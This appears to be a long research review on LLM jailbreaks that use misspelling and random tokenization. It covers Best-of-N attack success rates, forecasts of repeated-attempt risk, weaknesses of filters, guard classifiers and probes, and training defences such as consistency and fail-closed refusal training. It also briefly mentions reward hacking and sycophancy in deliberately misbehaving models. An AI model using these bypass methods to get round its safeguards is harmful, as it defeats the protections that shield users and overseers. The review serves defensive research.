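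In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. With random spelling variation, the share rose to 41 percent after 100 attempts and 78 percent after 10,000. For GPT-4o, the corresponding shares were 50 and 89 percent. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, so these shares would probably be lower on StrongREJECT's scale.

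Comparing many respelled attempts with one plain attempt changes both the spelling and the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore also sent each plain request 500 times. Depending on the model, varying the spelling drew harmful answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as repeating the plain text, so much of the effect comes from the variation. Chance still plays a large part in whether any one spelling works, because a successful variant drew another harmful answer only about 20 percent of the time when the researchers sent it again.

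*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for random spelling variation on three small open models with no added defences. Single attempts succeeded 11.3, 17.4 and 4.3 percent of the time, but within 100 attempts, 89, 92 and 62 percent of requests succeeded. If every request to the third model had a 4.3 percent chance of success on each attempt, about 99 percent would have succeeded within 100 attempts, so the requests must have differed widely in their chances of success.

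These figures apply to models that receive each variant as typed. A service could normalize the text first, but when Zhang and colleagues tried a simple method that evens out capitals and spaces, it did not turn any of the variants back into the same text. No comparable results are available for the newest commercial models.

### The power-law dispute

Sending thousands of variations of every request is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the result from a small number. Hughes and colleagues found that a *power law* fitted most of their data:

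−log(share after N attempts) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to each model. Once the share is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that have not yet drawn a harmful answer. Under a power law, that remainder shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. The researchers used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the share after 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

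If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls much faster than any power law. The average across requests can still follow a power law because p varies from one request to another. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens only if enough requests have a p very close to zero. Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard and the average falls more slowly.

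The row of the earlier table with rates spread evenly from 0 to 2 percent is a simple case. After 1,000 attempts, 5 percent of the requests have still not succeeded, and after 10,000 attempts, 0.5 percent. The explanation also accounts for Llama 3 8B, an exception where the share of unsuccessful requests fell faster than any power law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request had succeeded on this model within the permitted number of attempts. The model therefore had no group of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the decline.

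Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which leads to a power law for large N. To predict the share after N attempts from the share after a smaller number n, they use

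share after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how the rates are distributed near zero. The smaller α is, the more requests the model almost always refuses. For example, if 40 percent of requests have drawn a harmful answer after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or 70 percent, after 1,000. In their tests, which covered several kinds of attack, predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

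They also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random spelling variation did worse than a competing method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*. In his model, the rates follow a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer requests extremely close to zero than a beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts instead of settling at a fixed value. In his data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. The low starting value is weak evidence against Feng and colleagues because their law applies only to larger numbers of attempts, but the continued rise is harder for them to explain.

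Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 attempts and compared their predictions with results from up to 10,000 attempts on two small Qwen language models. Predictions of the share of requests still unanswered were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 with Biroli's model, and by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 with the beta distribution. If the exponent does rise, a forecast that holds it fixed will tend to underestimate the danger of many attempts. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed that their forecasts were too low for the language models that ended up answering the highest shares of requests.

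The two sides also disagree with a third account, by Halder and colleagues, in which the power law eventually becomes a much faster, exponential decline. Biroli attributes that change to test sets having a limited number of requests. Once the model has given a harmful answer to nearly all of them, the rest of the decline depends on the hardest request, and the decline for any one request is always exponential. When Biroli used larger sets, the change came later, as it should if this explanation is right.

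Biroli has the better evidence for very large numbers of attempts, but it comes from small models. Most of the experiments also added random noise to a model's internal representation of the text instead of changing the spelling, though a smaller check with changed characters supported the same overall pattern. The choice between the competing predictions matters less for a few hundred attempts. On one of the two Qwen models, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

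### False alarms in repeated tests

A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as a model's do. If a judge wrongly marked 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a 22 percent chance of at least one false alarm per request after 25 attempts, and a 63 percent chance after 100.

Vega and colleagues counted a request as a success only if the judge flagged more than a set share of its 25 answers. They chose that share using human ratings of 1,220 examples. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand.

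Biroli compared two automatic judges on the same answers, and the first marked 4.4 percent as unsafe while the second marked 0.3 percent. In a blind human check of flagged answers from one Qwen model, only 14 percent of those flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by the second. Biroli's curve fitted both judges' results, but the model looked much harder to break under the second, stricter judge. Up to 43 of the 400 requests never drew a harmful answer under that judge's labels, even after thousands of attempts.

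## Screening disguised requests from outside the model

A service can check a request before the model answers it, but people often use odd spelling to get past such checks. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages from a gaming platform popular with children, where an automated filter masks forbidden content. They studied 94 users whose messages the filter had masked and found that these users kept trying to get around it with leetspeak and alternative spellings, among other methods. The messages went to other players, not to a language model, but a filter in front of a language model has a similar weakness if the model can read spellings that the filter can't.

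| Screen | What it receives | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | The text, word by word | A corrected text for another screen to check |
| Characters-per-token filter | The text and its tokens | The average length of a token |
| Guard classifier | The text, cut into the classifier's own tokens | A verdict, such as safe or unsafe |
| Probe | The protected model's hidden states | A score for harmful intent |

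### Restoring the spelling

Sperduti and Moreo distinguish spelling correction, which repairs accidental typos, from text normalization, which turns any unconventional form, such as slang, into a standard one.

The simplest normalization works on single characters. It changes capitals to lower case, replaces decorative forms such as circled letters with plain ones, and removes extra spaces. These steps turn "GaDReN" into "gadren" but not "garden", because none of them moves a letter. For that reason, this kind of normalization merged none of the random variants that Zhang and colleagues tried. It also leaves a Cyrillic "е" unchanged, because that is a separate letter, and it can't safely turn every "4" into an "a".

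Undoing a scramble takes a rule that ignores letter order. For example, sorting the inner letters turns both "garden" and "gadren" into "gadern". But the same rule merges "form" with "from", and it can't restore a missing letter.

In *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) built this idea into a spelling corrector inspired by research on how people read jumbled words. For each word, their network receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, so "garden" and "gadren" produce the same input. The network works through the sentence word by word, choosing the most probable word from a list of 10,000. It uses information from earlier words to decide between "form" and "from".

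| Corrector | Inner letters shuffled | One inner letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-character network | 99.0% | 85.7% | 96.7% |
| Enchant, a common spell checker | 57.2% | 37.0% | 88.5% |
| Network that reads letters in order | 17.2% | 21.3% | 35.0% |

The table shows how many distorted words each system restored. Deletion was hardest for the semi-character network because it removes information. For instance, "place" without its "l" becomes "pace", which is also a word. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspect that ordinary spell checkers look only for words a few edits away, which fails when many letters have moved. Enchant, for example, turned "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" into "Brigade Nerviness". None of the distortions changed the first or last letter, so the results don't show how the network handles changes there.

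*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested a similar corrector in front of a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The most damaging change to one inner letter per review cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 percent. The corrector raised it to 75 percent.

Words outside the corrector's vocabulary caused much of the difficulty. Pruthi and colleagues tried passing these words on unchanged, replacing them with a neutral word such as "a", and sending them to a second corrector trained on more text. With the second corrector, 6.9 percent of words were restored incorrectly, compared with 10.2 percent when unknown words were passed on unchanged and 10.6 percent when they were replaced with a neutral word.

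However, a corrector that makes fewer mistakes does not always protect the classifier better. An attacker can try many misspellings, and each different output from the corrector is another chance to fool the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues call this property *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = (number of different outputs) / (number of misspelled versions)

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "garden". One corrector restores seven and leaves the other three unchanged, producing four different outputs from ten inputs, a sensitivity of 0.4. Another restores six and replaces the other four with "a", producing two different outputs, a sensitivity of 0.2. The second corrector makes more mistakes but gives the attacker fewer options. Pruthi and colleagues found that the most robust correctors had both few errors and low sensitivity.

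Correcting misspelled text may do little for a language model that can already read it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that looked for typos and repaired them before four open-weight models answered maths problems or yes-or-no questions. It was fairly good at finding the typos, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81. (F1 combines the share of typos found with the share of detections that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) But the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and they reliably lowered it in one. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed small gains.

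A service can correct the spelling only in the copy that its filter checks and give the model the original, so that the corrections don't harm the answers. The filter can still flag a harmless request if the corrector turns a rare name into an alarming word. Sperduti and Moreo also point out that there is often no single correct form, as with "labor" and "labour", and that normalization can erase features of a dialect.

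### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a filter that makes no attempt to understand the text. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens only for common strings, so disguised text usually breaks into shorter ones. The filter flags a text if this average falls below a threshold:

characters per token = (characters in the text) / (tokens in the text)

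In one of their examples, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.79 characters per token. After a three-letter alphabet shift, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, and the thresholds for Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 are between 2.69 and 2.81. The filter adds almost no computation because the service has to tokenize the text anyway.

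Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five disguises: leetspeak, reversed text, an alphabet shift, Base64 and binary code. The filter distinguished plain prompts from disguised ones with 99.1 to 99.8 percent accuracy, depending on the disguise and the tokenizer. They seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts, which would make these figures slightly too high.

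The errors were probably mostly false alarms. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6 percent for leetspeak, the alphabet shift, Base64 and binary code. Such different disguises would be unlikely to give the same figure unless the filter caught nearly all of them and the errors came from the plain prompts. If so, because half the texts in each comparison were plain, the filter flagged about 0.8 percent of plain prompts, and between 0.4 and 1.2 percent across the four tokenizers. If only one request in 1,000 were disguised, a 0.8 percent rate would make about eight of every nine flags false alarms.

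The filter would probably miss most ordinary misspelling. The 613-character passage would fall below the threshold only if its token count rose by 64 percent. In the experiments described earlier, typos lengthened GPT-2's input by 8 percent, and shuffling the inner letters of words lengthened GPT-3.5's by 46.5 percent. The same increases would leave the passage at about 4.4 and 3.3 characters per token. This is a rough estimate because the tokenizers differ, and Zychlinski and Kainan tested neither typos nor scrambled words. If it is right, the filter would not flag people for careless typing, but it would also miss requests disguised by shuffling inner letters, the most familiar kind of scrambling.

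They did not test program code either. Code often contains abbreviations, symbols and long random identifiers that look much like Base64, so a service for programmers would need to set its own threshold.

The filter worked even on prompts of about three tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan check every run of five tokens separately to find a disguised passage inside a normal text. But a long text contains many such runs, and any of them could trigger a false alarm, for instance because of an unusual surname.

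The filter failed on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. To recognise such text, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. They decode each token separately and compute

ratio = (total characters in the separately decoded tokens) / (characters in the text)

The ratio is 1 for English. The Chinese greeting 你好吗 has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens. Each token decodes to at least one character, often a meaningless placeholder, so the decoded text has at least six characters and the ratio is at least 2. This check can exempt ordinary Chinese and Arabic from the filter, but it does not detect disguised text in those scripts. The tests also did not cover other languages that use the Latin alphabet, whose words often break into more tokens than English words.

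### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier classifies text by its meaning, but it has its own tokenizer and training. It may split a misspelled word differently from the model it protects, and so fail to recognise a word that the model can still interpret. Developers therefore need to test a guard on every kind of text the protected model can read, and to repeat the tests when they replace that model with a more capable one.

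*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much misspelling affects guard models in Polish. The researchers made between 1 and 20 random changes to each of 900 texts, including typos, swapped letters, scanning errors and missing accents. Llama Guard 3's F1 score fell from 0.840 to 0.753, and WildGuard's from 0.766 to 0.675. The score of HerBERT, a much smaller Polish model that the researchers trained on their own data, fell only from 0.927 to 0.913. Adding a large amount of translated training data raised HerBERT's score to 0.935 on normal text but lowered it to 0.879 on misspelled text, so the less robust version would have looked better in a test on normal text alone.

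*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports two kinds of error for 15 guards on Russian requests: missing harmful texts and flagging harmless ones. An F1 score doesn't show which kind a guard made. The alterations tested included random capitals, inserted symbols, Russian written in Latin letters, text typed in the wrong keyboard layout and informal rewriting.

| Guard | Harmless requests flagged, original | Harmless requests flagged, altered | Harmful requests missed, original | Harmful requests missed, altered |
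|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason 8B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| SingGuard 2B | 1% | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 43% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | 24% | 38% | 16% |

Most of these guards missed more harmful requests after the alterations. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer, but it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests, so it seems to have become more likely to flag altered text in general.

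The table probably exaggerates the rise in false alarms, because the original harmless requests included many that the researchers never altered. In a separate scoring run, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6 percent of all the original harmless requests and 13.9 percent of the altered ones. Before alteration, it flagged 5.3 percent of the 450 requests that the researchers later changed. These 450 are a demanding test because each shares its topic with a harmful request, as a pharmacology question might with one about illegal drugs.

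Over six rounds of added training data and one change of training method, Oblakov and colleagues could not reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms in their guard model. Versions that caught more disguised harmful requests repeatedly flagged more harmless altered ones, and versions that flagged fewer harmless ones missed more harmful ones. Every version had only 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger guard might do better. The highest false-alarm rate, 26.2 percent, was for harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for anyone who switches between Russian and English.

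A guard can also check the model's answer, which usually has normal spelling even when the request does not. This avoids much of the problem with disguised requests but also causes false alarms. When Oblakov and colleagues ran their guard on 71 safe replies to attempted attacks, without the requests, it flagged 40.

### Probes and nearby typos

A probe avoids the mismatch between tokenizers because it uses the protected model's own hidden states. It also adds little computation, since the model computes those states anyway. But David and colleagues found that ordinary typos can cause a probe to misclassify a request that the model still understands.

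In the same three open models that they used to test refusals, a wrong-key typo rotated the hidden state at its own token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees and hardly changed its length. The typos left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so a finer split can't explain the rotation. For a rotation of this kind, the distance that the hidden state moves is

distance = 2 × length × sin(angle / 2)

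A rotation of 43 degrees moves the state by 73 percent of its length, and a rotation of 56 degrees moves it by 94 percent. The larger this distance, the more a simple probe's score can change. But about ten tokens later, the effect was below 15 percent of its original size.

Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, so typos near the end reduce detection the most. David and colleagues trained such a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on messages from 29 collections, about a third of them malicious. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4 percent of malicious messages in their original form, but only 85.4 percent after an average of 3.3 small typos per message, mostly near the end. Changing the threshold could not restore the original performance, because some malicious messages now scored like harmless ones. A more complex classifier at the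 same token lost just as much, so the problem was the probe's reliance on that token rather than its simplicity.

| Last-token probe | Caught, original messages | Caught, messages with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on messages with typos | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reading after about 30 added tokens | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The most effective repair adds a short, fixed text after the user's message and reads the probe at the end of that text, where most of the typo's effect has faded. It then removes the text before the model answers. Processing the extra tokens took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

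A probe can also combine the hidden states of all the tokens in the message. Such probes lost at most half a percentage point when the typos were near the end. With a typo in every second word, even the best of them lost 3.8 points. One that gave every token equal weight lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the standard last-token probe.

Unfamiliar kinds of messages were a bigger problem than typos. David and colleagues trained the standard probe on 28 of the collections and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each collection. Its overall accuracy on messages without added typos was 77.5 percent, compared with above 99 percent when the training data included messages from every collection. Reading after the added text raised accuracy only to 81.5 percent. All the probe results come from one model.

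### False alarms for people who spell differently

People writing in a second language, dialect speakers and people with dyslexia may use unusual spellings in most of their messages. If a screen raises more false alarms on misspelled text, these users will get more of them, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Based on the results for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, ten harmless questions on sensitive topics would raise roughly 1.4 false alarms if the text resembled the altered requests, compared with 0.5 in normal spelling. The real difference for most people is probably smaller, because many of those alterations are more severe than ordinary misspelling.

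The evidence on dialect is mixed and comes from related systems. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are biased against African American Language and towards White Mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Gemma 3 gave evasive answers to 28.6 percent of prompts when the user's profile listed them as Black and 20.0 percent when it listed them as White. Dialect without a stated identity did not trigger these extra refusals. Neither study tested a screen outside the model, and a screen could respond differently from the model it protects.

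Random typos may also poorly represent how particular groups write. Many people with dyslexia spell words by sound, as in "fotograf". Oblakov and colleagues included phonetic spellings in their guard's training data but not in its test, so their error rates don't cover such spellings. A better test would collect harmless requests from each group, rewrite each in standard spelling, and compare how often the screen flags the two versions. Until a service has such results, it can limit the harm by checking unusually spelled requests more closely and blocking them only if their meaning is harmful.

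## Training models to refuse whatever the spelling

A screen doesn't change the model, which may still be less likely to refuse a disguised request that gets past the screen. Developers can instead train the model to refuse these requests, most obviously by adding misspelled harmful requests paired with refusals to the safety training. *Consistency training*, a more general method, teaches a model to respond to an altered request as it already responds to the normal one, so nobody has to write the refusals.

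### Consistency training step by step

Wolf and colleagues used this method to make refusals hold under retokenization. They start with two identical copies of a chat model and train only one, keeping the other frozen as a reference. The reference receives a request in its normal tokens and generates an answer, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. The researchers then split the same request into tokens in eight other ways, chosen at random. For each version, the trained copy predicts every token of the reference's answer from the request and the answer's earlier tokens. Training brings these predictions closer to the reference's.

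The simplest loss uses only the answer itself. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives it as

loss = −Σ log P(y | x′)

where y is the reference's answer and the sum covers all the altered versions x′. The loss is low when the trained copy finds that answer probable whichever version it reads.

The main version in Wolf and colleagues' experiments compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token:

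loss for one version = Σⱼ Σᵥ P_ref(v | x, y before j) × log [P_ref(v | x, y before j) / P_new(v | x′, y before j)]

Here x is the request in normal tokens, j is a position in the answer, and v is any token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the trained copy, given the altered request, assigns every token the same probability as the reference does given the normal one. Suppose the reference assigns a probability of 99 percent to "Sorry" as the first token and 1 percent to "Sure". If the trained copy's probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, this position adds 0.46 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If they are 95 and 5 percent, it adds 0.02.

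Another version compares hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

loss for one layer = ‖h_new(x′) − h_ref(x)‖² / ‖h_ref(x)‖²

The division is necessary because hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, and the later layers would otherwise dominate the average.

In every version, the loss also includes the request in its normal tokens, which keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting. To save computation, Wolf and colleagues trained on only the two altered versions with the highest loss. Using all eight made no detectable difference.

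### Why only the request changes

Training could also retokenize the answer, but this makes the task harder in a way that no model can overcome. With the toy vocabulary used earlier, "garden" has 11 valid tokenizations. If training picks one at random each time the word appears in an answer, the model can't know which is coming. The best it can do is give each a probability of 1/11, which adds log 11, or about 2.4, to the loss for that word. Wolf and colleagues prove the general rule:

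lowest possible loss with retokenized answers = lowest possible loss on the text + H

H is the entropy of the random tokenizer, which measures how unpredictably it cuts text. It is zero if the tokenizer always cuts a text the same way. A model that reaches this minimum has also learned to write in random pieces. When Wolf and colleagues heavily retokenized both requests and answers, between 42 and 92 percent of the tokens the models wrote differed from the canonical tokenization. When they retokenized only the requests, the figure was below 0.1 percent.

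Retokenizing the request adds no such term to the lowest possible loss, which is still the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the request is known. The text is the same, so the right answer is the same, and a model that ignores token boundaries can do as well as one given only normal tokens.

This proof doesn't apply to misspellings, because a misspelled request is a different text. Someone who asks a model to correct the spelling of "gadren" needs a different answer from someone who asks about "garden". Training a model to treat every misspelling like the original would sometimes teach it the wrong answer. The proof also concerns the lowest loss a model could reach, so it doesn't guarantee that a short training run will preserve the model's other abilities.

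### Results for retokenized and misspelled requests

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on 320 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. They then tested each version of the model on 200 other harmful requests, searching separately for tokenizations that would make that version give a harmful answer. They measured needless refusals with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | Harmful answers under the search | Safe questions refused |
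|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Model's own answers, normal tokens only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Consistency on outputs, harmless requests only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Random splitting of both requests and answers, light | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Ready-made answers and refusals, retokenized requests | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency on outputs | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency on hidden states | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Both forms of consistency training nearly eliminated the harmful answers without making this model refuse more safe questions. Training on ready-made answers from a public collection of instructions worked just as well against the search. In the run shown, it more than tripled refusals of safe questions, but in two further runs the model refused only 9.2 and 11.0 percent of them.

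The retokenization has to be heavy. In the main experiment, the altered requests had on average 3.6 times as many tokens as the originals. When they had only 1.3 times as many, the rate of harmful answers was 16.5 percent.

Training also has to include harmful requests. Training on harmless requests alone cut the distance between the hidden states for normal and retokenized harmful requests by about three quarters in the final layer, yet the model still gave harmful answers to 31.5 percent of requests under the search. Teaching a model to represent two versions of a request similarly is therefore not enough to make it refuse both. After training on harmful requests alone, the model refused 46.5 percent of ordinary harmless instructions. Training on both kinds of request preserved the refusal signal, which a probe fitted before training detected in 92 percent of the attacked requests, up from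 32 percent.

In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, training on more versions of each request did not make up for having fewer distinct requests. When the researchers cut the number of distinct requests to one eighth and replaced the rest with extra retokenizations of those that remained, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2.2 to 20.6 percent. A version of the training that matched hidden states at the end of the prompt and throughout the answer did not have this problem. Each figure comes from a single training run.

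None of this training included misspellings. When the 200 harmful requests each contained eight random wrong letters, the untrained model gave 39 harmful answers, the model trained on hidden states gave two, and the model trained on outputs gave none. A model trained only on harmless requests gave 53, so that training offered no protection, although the increase over the untrained model could be chance.

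The trained models don't seem to have achieved this by refusing everything that looks odd. With the same number of wrong letters, refusals of ordinary harmless instructions did not change, and refusals of the safe but dangerous-sounding questions rose by 6.4 percentage points for the model trained on outputs. This evidence is a little uncertain because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed between 7 and 30 percent of refusals, depending on the model. The training also didn't make the models better at reading misspelled text, since wrong letters changed their answers to harmless instructions as much as before.

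### Lost accuracy and other attacks

In the next table, the first three results columns give the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from each of three models under three attacks: a search for the worst tokenization, an added string of optimised text, and a search for the most damaging letter changes. The last two columns give accuracy on school maths problems and on a test of following instructions. The rates for OLMo 2 differ slightly from those in the table above because they come from separate tests.

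| Model | Consistency training | Tokenization search | Added text | Letter search | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | None | 40.0% | 65.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Outputs | 2.8% | 81.6% | 41.6% | 79.0% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Hidden states | 3.2% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 77.6% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 32.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% | 75.9% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Outputs | 0.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 68.4% | 47.7% |
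| Llama 3.2 3B | Hidden states | 1.5% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 73.5% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 38.5% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Outputs | 9.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hidden states | 4.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 29.0% |

Random wrong letters almost never got past the trained versions of OLMo 2, but letters chosen by a search to cause harm succeeded nearly as often as before training. Resisting random misspellings is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who tests many spellings and keeps the best one. Llama improved more against this search, and Gemma had been hard to attack this way from the start.

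Training on outputs made two of the three models more vulnerable to added text. Training on hidden states made all three less vulnerable to that attack, but it seriously damaged the smaller models. Gemma lost most of its ability to solve maths problems, and Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 57.5 to 28.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Both models also sometimes produced degenerate text, such as a single token repeated many times. Matching hidden states along the whole answer did less damage, lowering Gemma's maths score by 7.7 points, but it left that model more vulnerable to added text than no training did.

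Llama's rate of refusing safe questions rose from 6 percent to between 11 and 19 percent, but Gemma's did not rise.

Some of these losses may be avoidable. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant of the method improved safety with little loss of ability.

### Consistency with the model's own mistakes

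Earlier consistency training dealt with misleading context. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same answer whether or not a prompt included a user's mistaken opinion or presented a harmful request as role-play. They tested four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

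They chose the model's own answers as targets because ready-made answers may follow outdated rules about what to refuse, and answers from an older, weaker model can make a newer one worse. Wolf and colleagues' results support the second point. Training OLMo 2 on ready-made answers lowered its maths score by 12.8 points, compared with 3.3 for consistency training on outputs.

Irpan and colleagues found that matching outputs reduced harmful answers more than matching hidden states did, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiments matching hidden states protected better against added text. One possible reason is that two tokenizations of a request are the same text, so it makes sense for a model to represent them identically, while a request with a story wrapped around it is different text. Irpan and colleagues could compare hidden states only over the final stretch of tokens that both prompts shared.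 With typos scattered through a request, that stretch would begin only after the last typo.

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the target, so if a model wrongly answers a harmful request in plain spelling, the training teaches it to answer the misspelled versions too. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports a test of seven consistency methods, including some that compare repeated answers, on 108 open models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but they made models more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. A developer should therefore correct a model's refusals in plain spelling before extending them to other spellings.

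### Stochastic tokenization

*Stochastic tokenization* trains a model on randomly chosen tokenizations without a frozen reference. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, used it to train Llama 3.2 1B on simple questions about words, such as which word in a list is the shortest. After ordinary training, the model answered 94 percent of questions correctly with normal tokens and 64 percent with random ones. When a search picked the most damaging tokenization of each question, accuracy fell to 6.1 percent. Training on random tokenizations raised accuracy under the same kind of search to 69.6 percent.

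StochasTok, an existing method for choosing tokenizations, repeatedly splits one token into two. It can never split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues instead sampled uniformly from all tokenizations with a given number of extra tokens, which gave better protection against the search.

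Even without further training, a model can handle unusual tokens better when the prompt includes examples that use them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 81.8 percent of randomly tokenized questions correctly after seeing ten solved examples that were also randomly tokenized, compared with 70.3 percent when the examples were tokenized normally.

Steger and colleagues didn't test how StochasTok affects refusals, but Wolf and colleagues did. Light splitting of requests and answers halved the rate of harmful answers under the search (see the first table), but lowered OLMo 2's maths score by 17.3 points. Much heavier splitting cut the rate to 4.5 percent, but the model then wrote a lot of its own text in unusual tokens. Consistency training worked better than StochasTok and did less damage to the model.

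### Fail-closed training

Coalson and Hong changed how the model produces a refusal, without altering any requests during training. A *fail-closed* system defaults to the safe state when part of it breaks, like a gas valve that shuts when the power goes out. Ordinary chat models fail open, because suppressing one direction in their hidden states can be enough to stop them from refusing.

Fail-closed training repeats the same cycle ten times. It first finds a direction in the hidden states that currently controls refusal. It then removes that direction, together with all those found in earlier rounds, from every layer while the model reads harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The removal is

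h′ = h − QQᵀh

where h is a hidden state and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 3, 4) and the first two rounds found directions that lie along its first two numbers. Removing both leaves (0, 0, 4), so the model has to learn to refuse using the third number. Harmless requests go through with nothing removed, and a second loss keeps the model's answers to them close to the original model's. Once training ends, all the directions stay in place, and an attack has to suppress several of them at once.

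In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers to only 1 percent. In a comparison model, each round of training had removed only the newest direction, and removing all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97 percent. Only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds produced mechanisms that a single direction can't describe.

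Training reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 28.4 to 1.6 percent across six kinds of attack on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The best competing defence reached 2.1 percent, a difference that could be chance, but it refused more harmless requests. Average accuracy on general tests barely changed, from 63.4 to 62.9 percent. The effect on safe questions that sound dangerous varied by model. Llama 2 7B answered 72 percent of them before training and 46 percent afterwards, while Qwen2.5 14B went from 94 to 96 percent.

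Coalson and Hong also removed all the vowels from harmful requests. On average, 3.5 percent of these requests drew a harmful answer before training and 0.1 percent after it. At 200 requests per model, that means harmful answers fell from 35 to one, and 18 of the 35 came from Llama 3 8B. The low starting rate doesn't show how many requests the models refused and how many they couldn't read.

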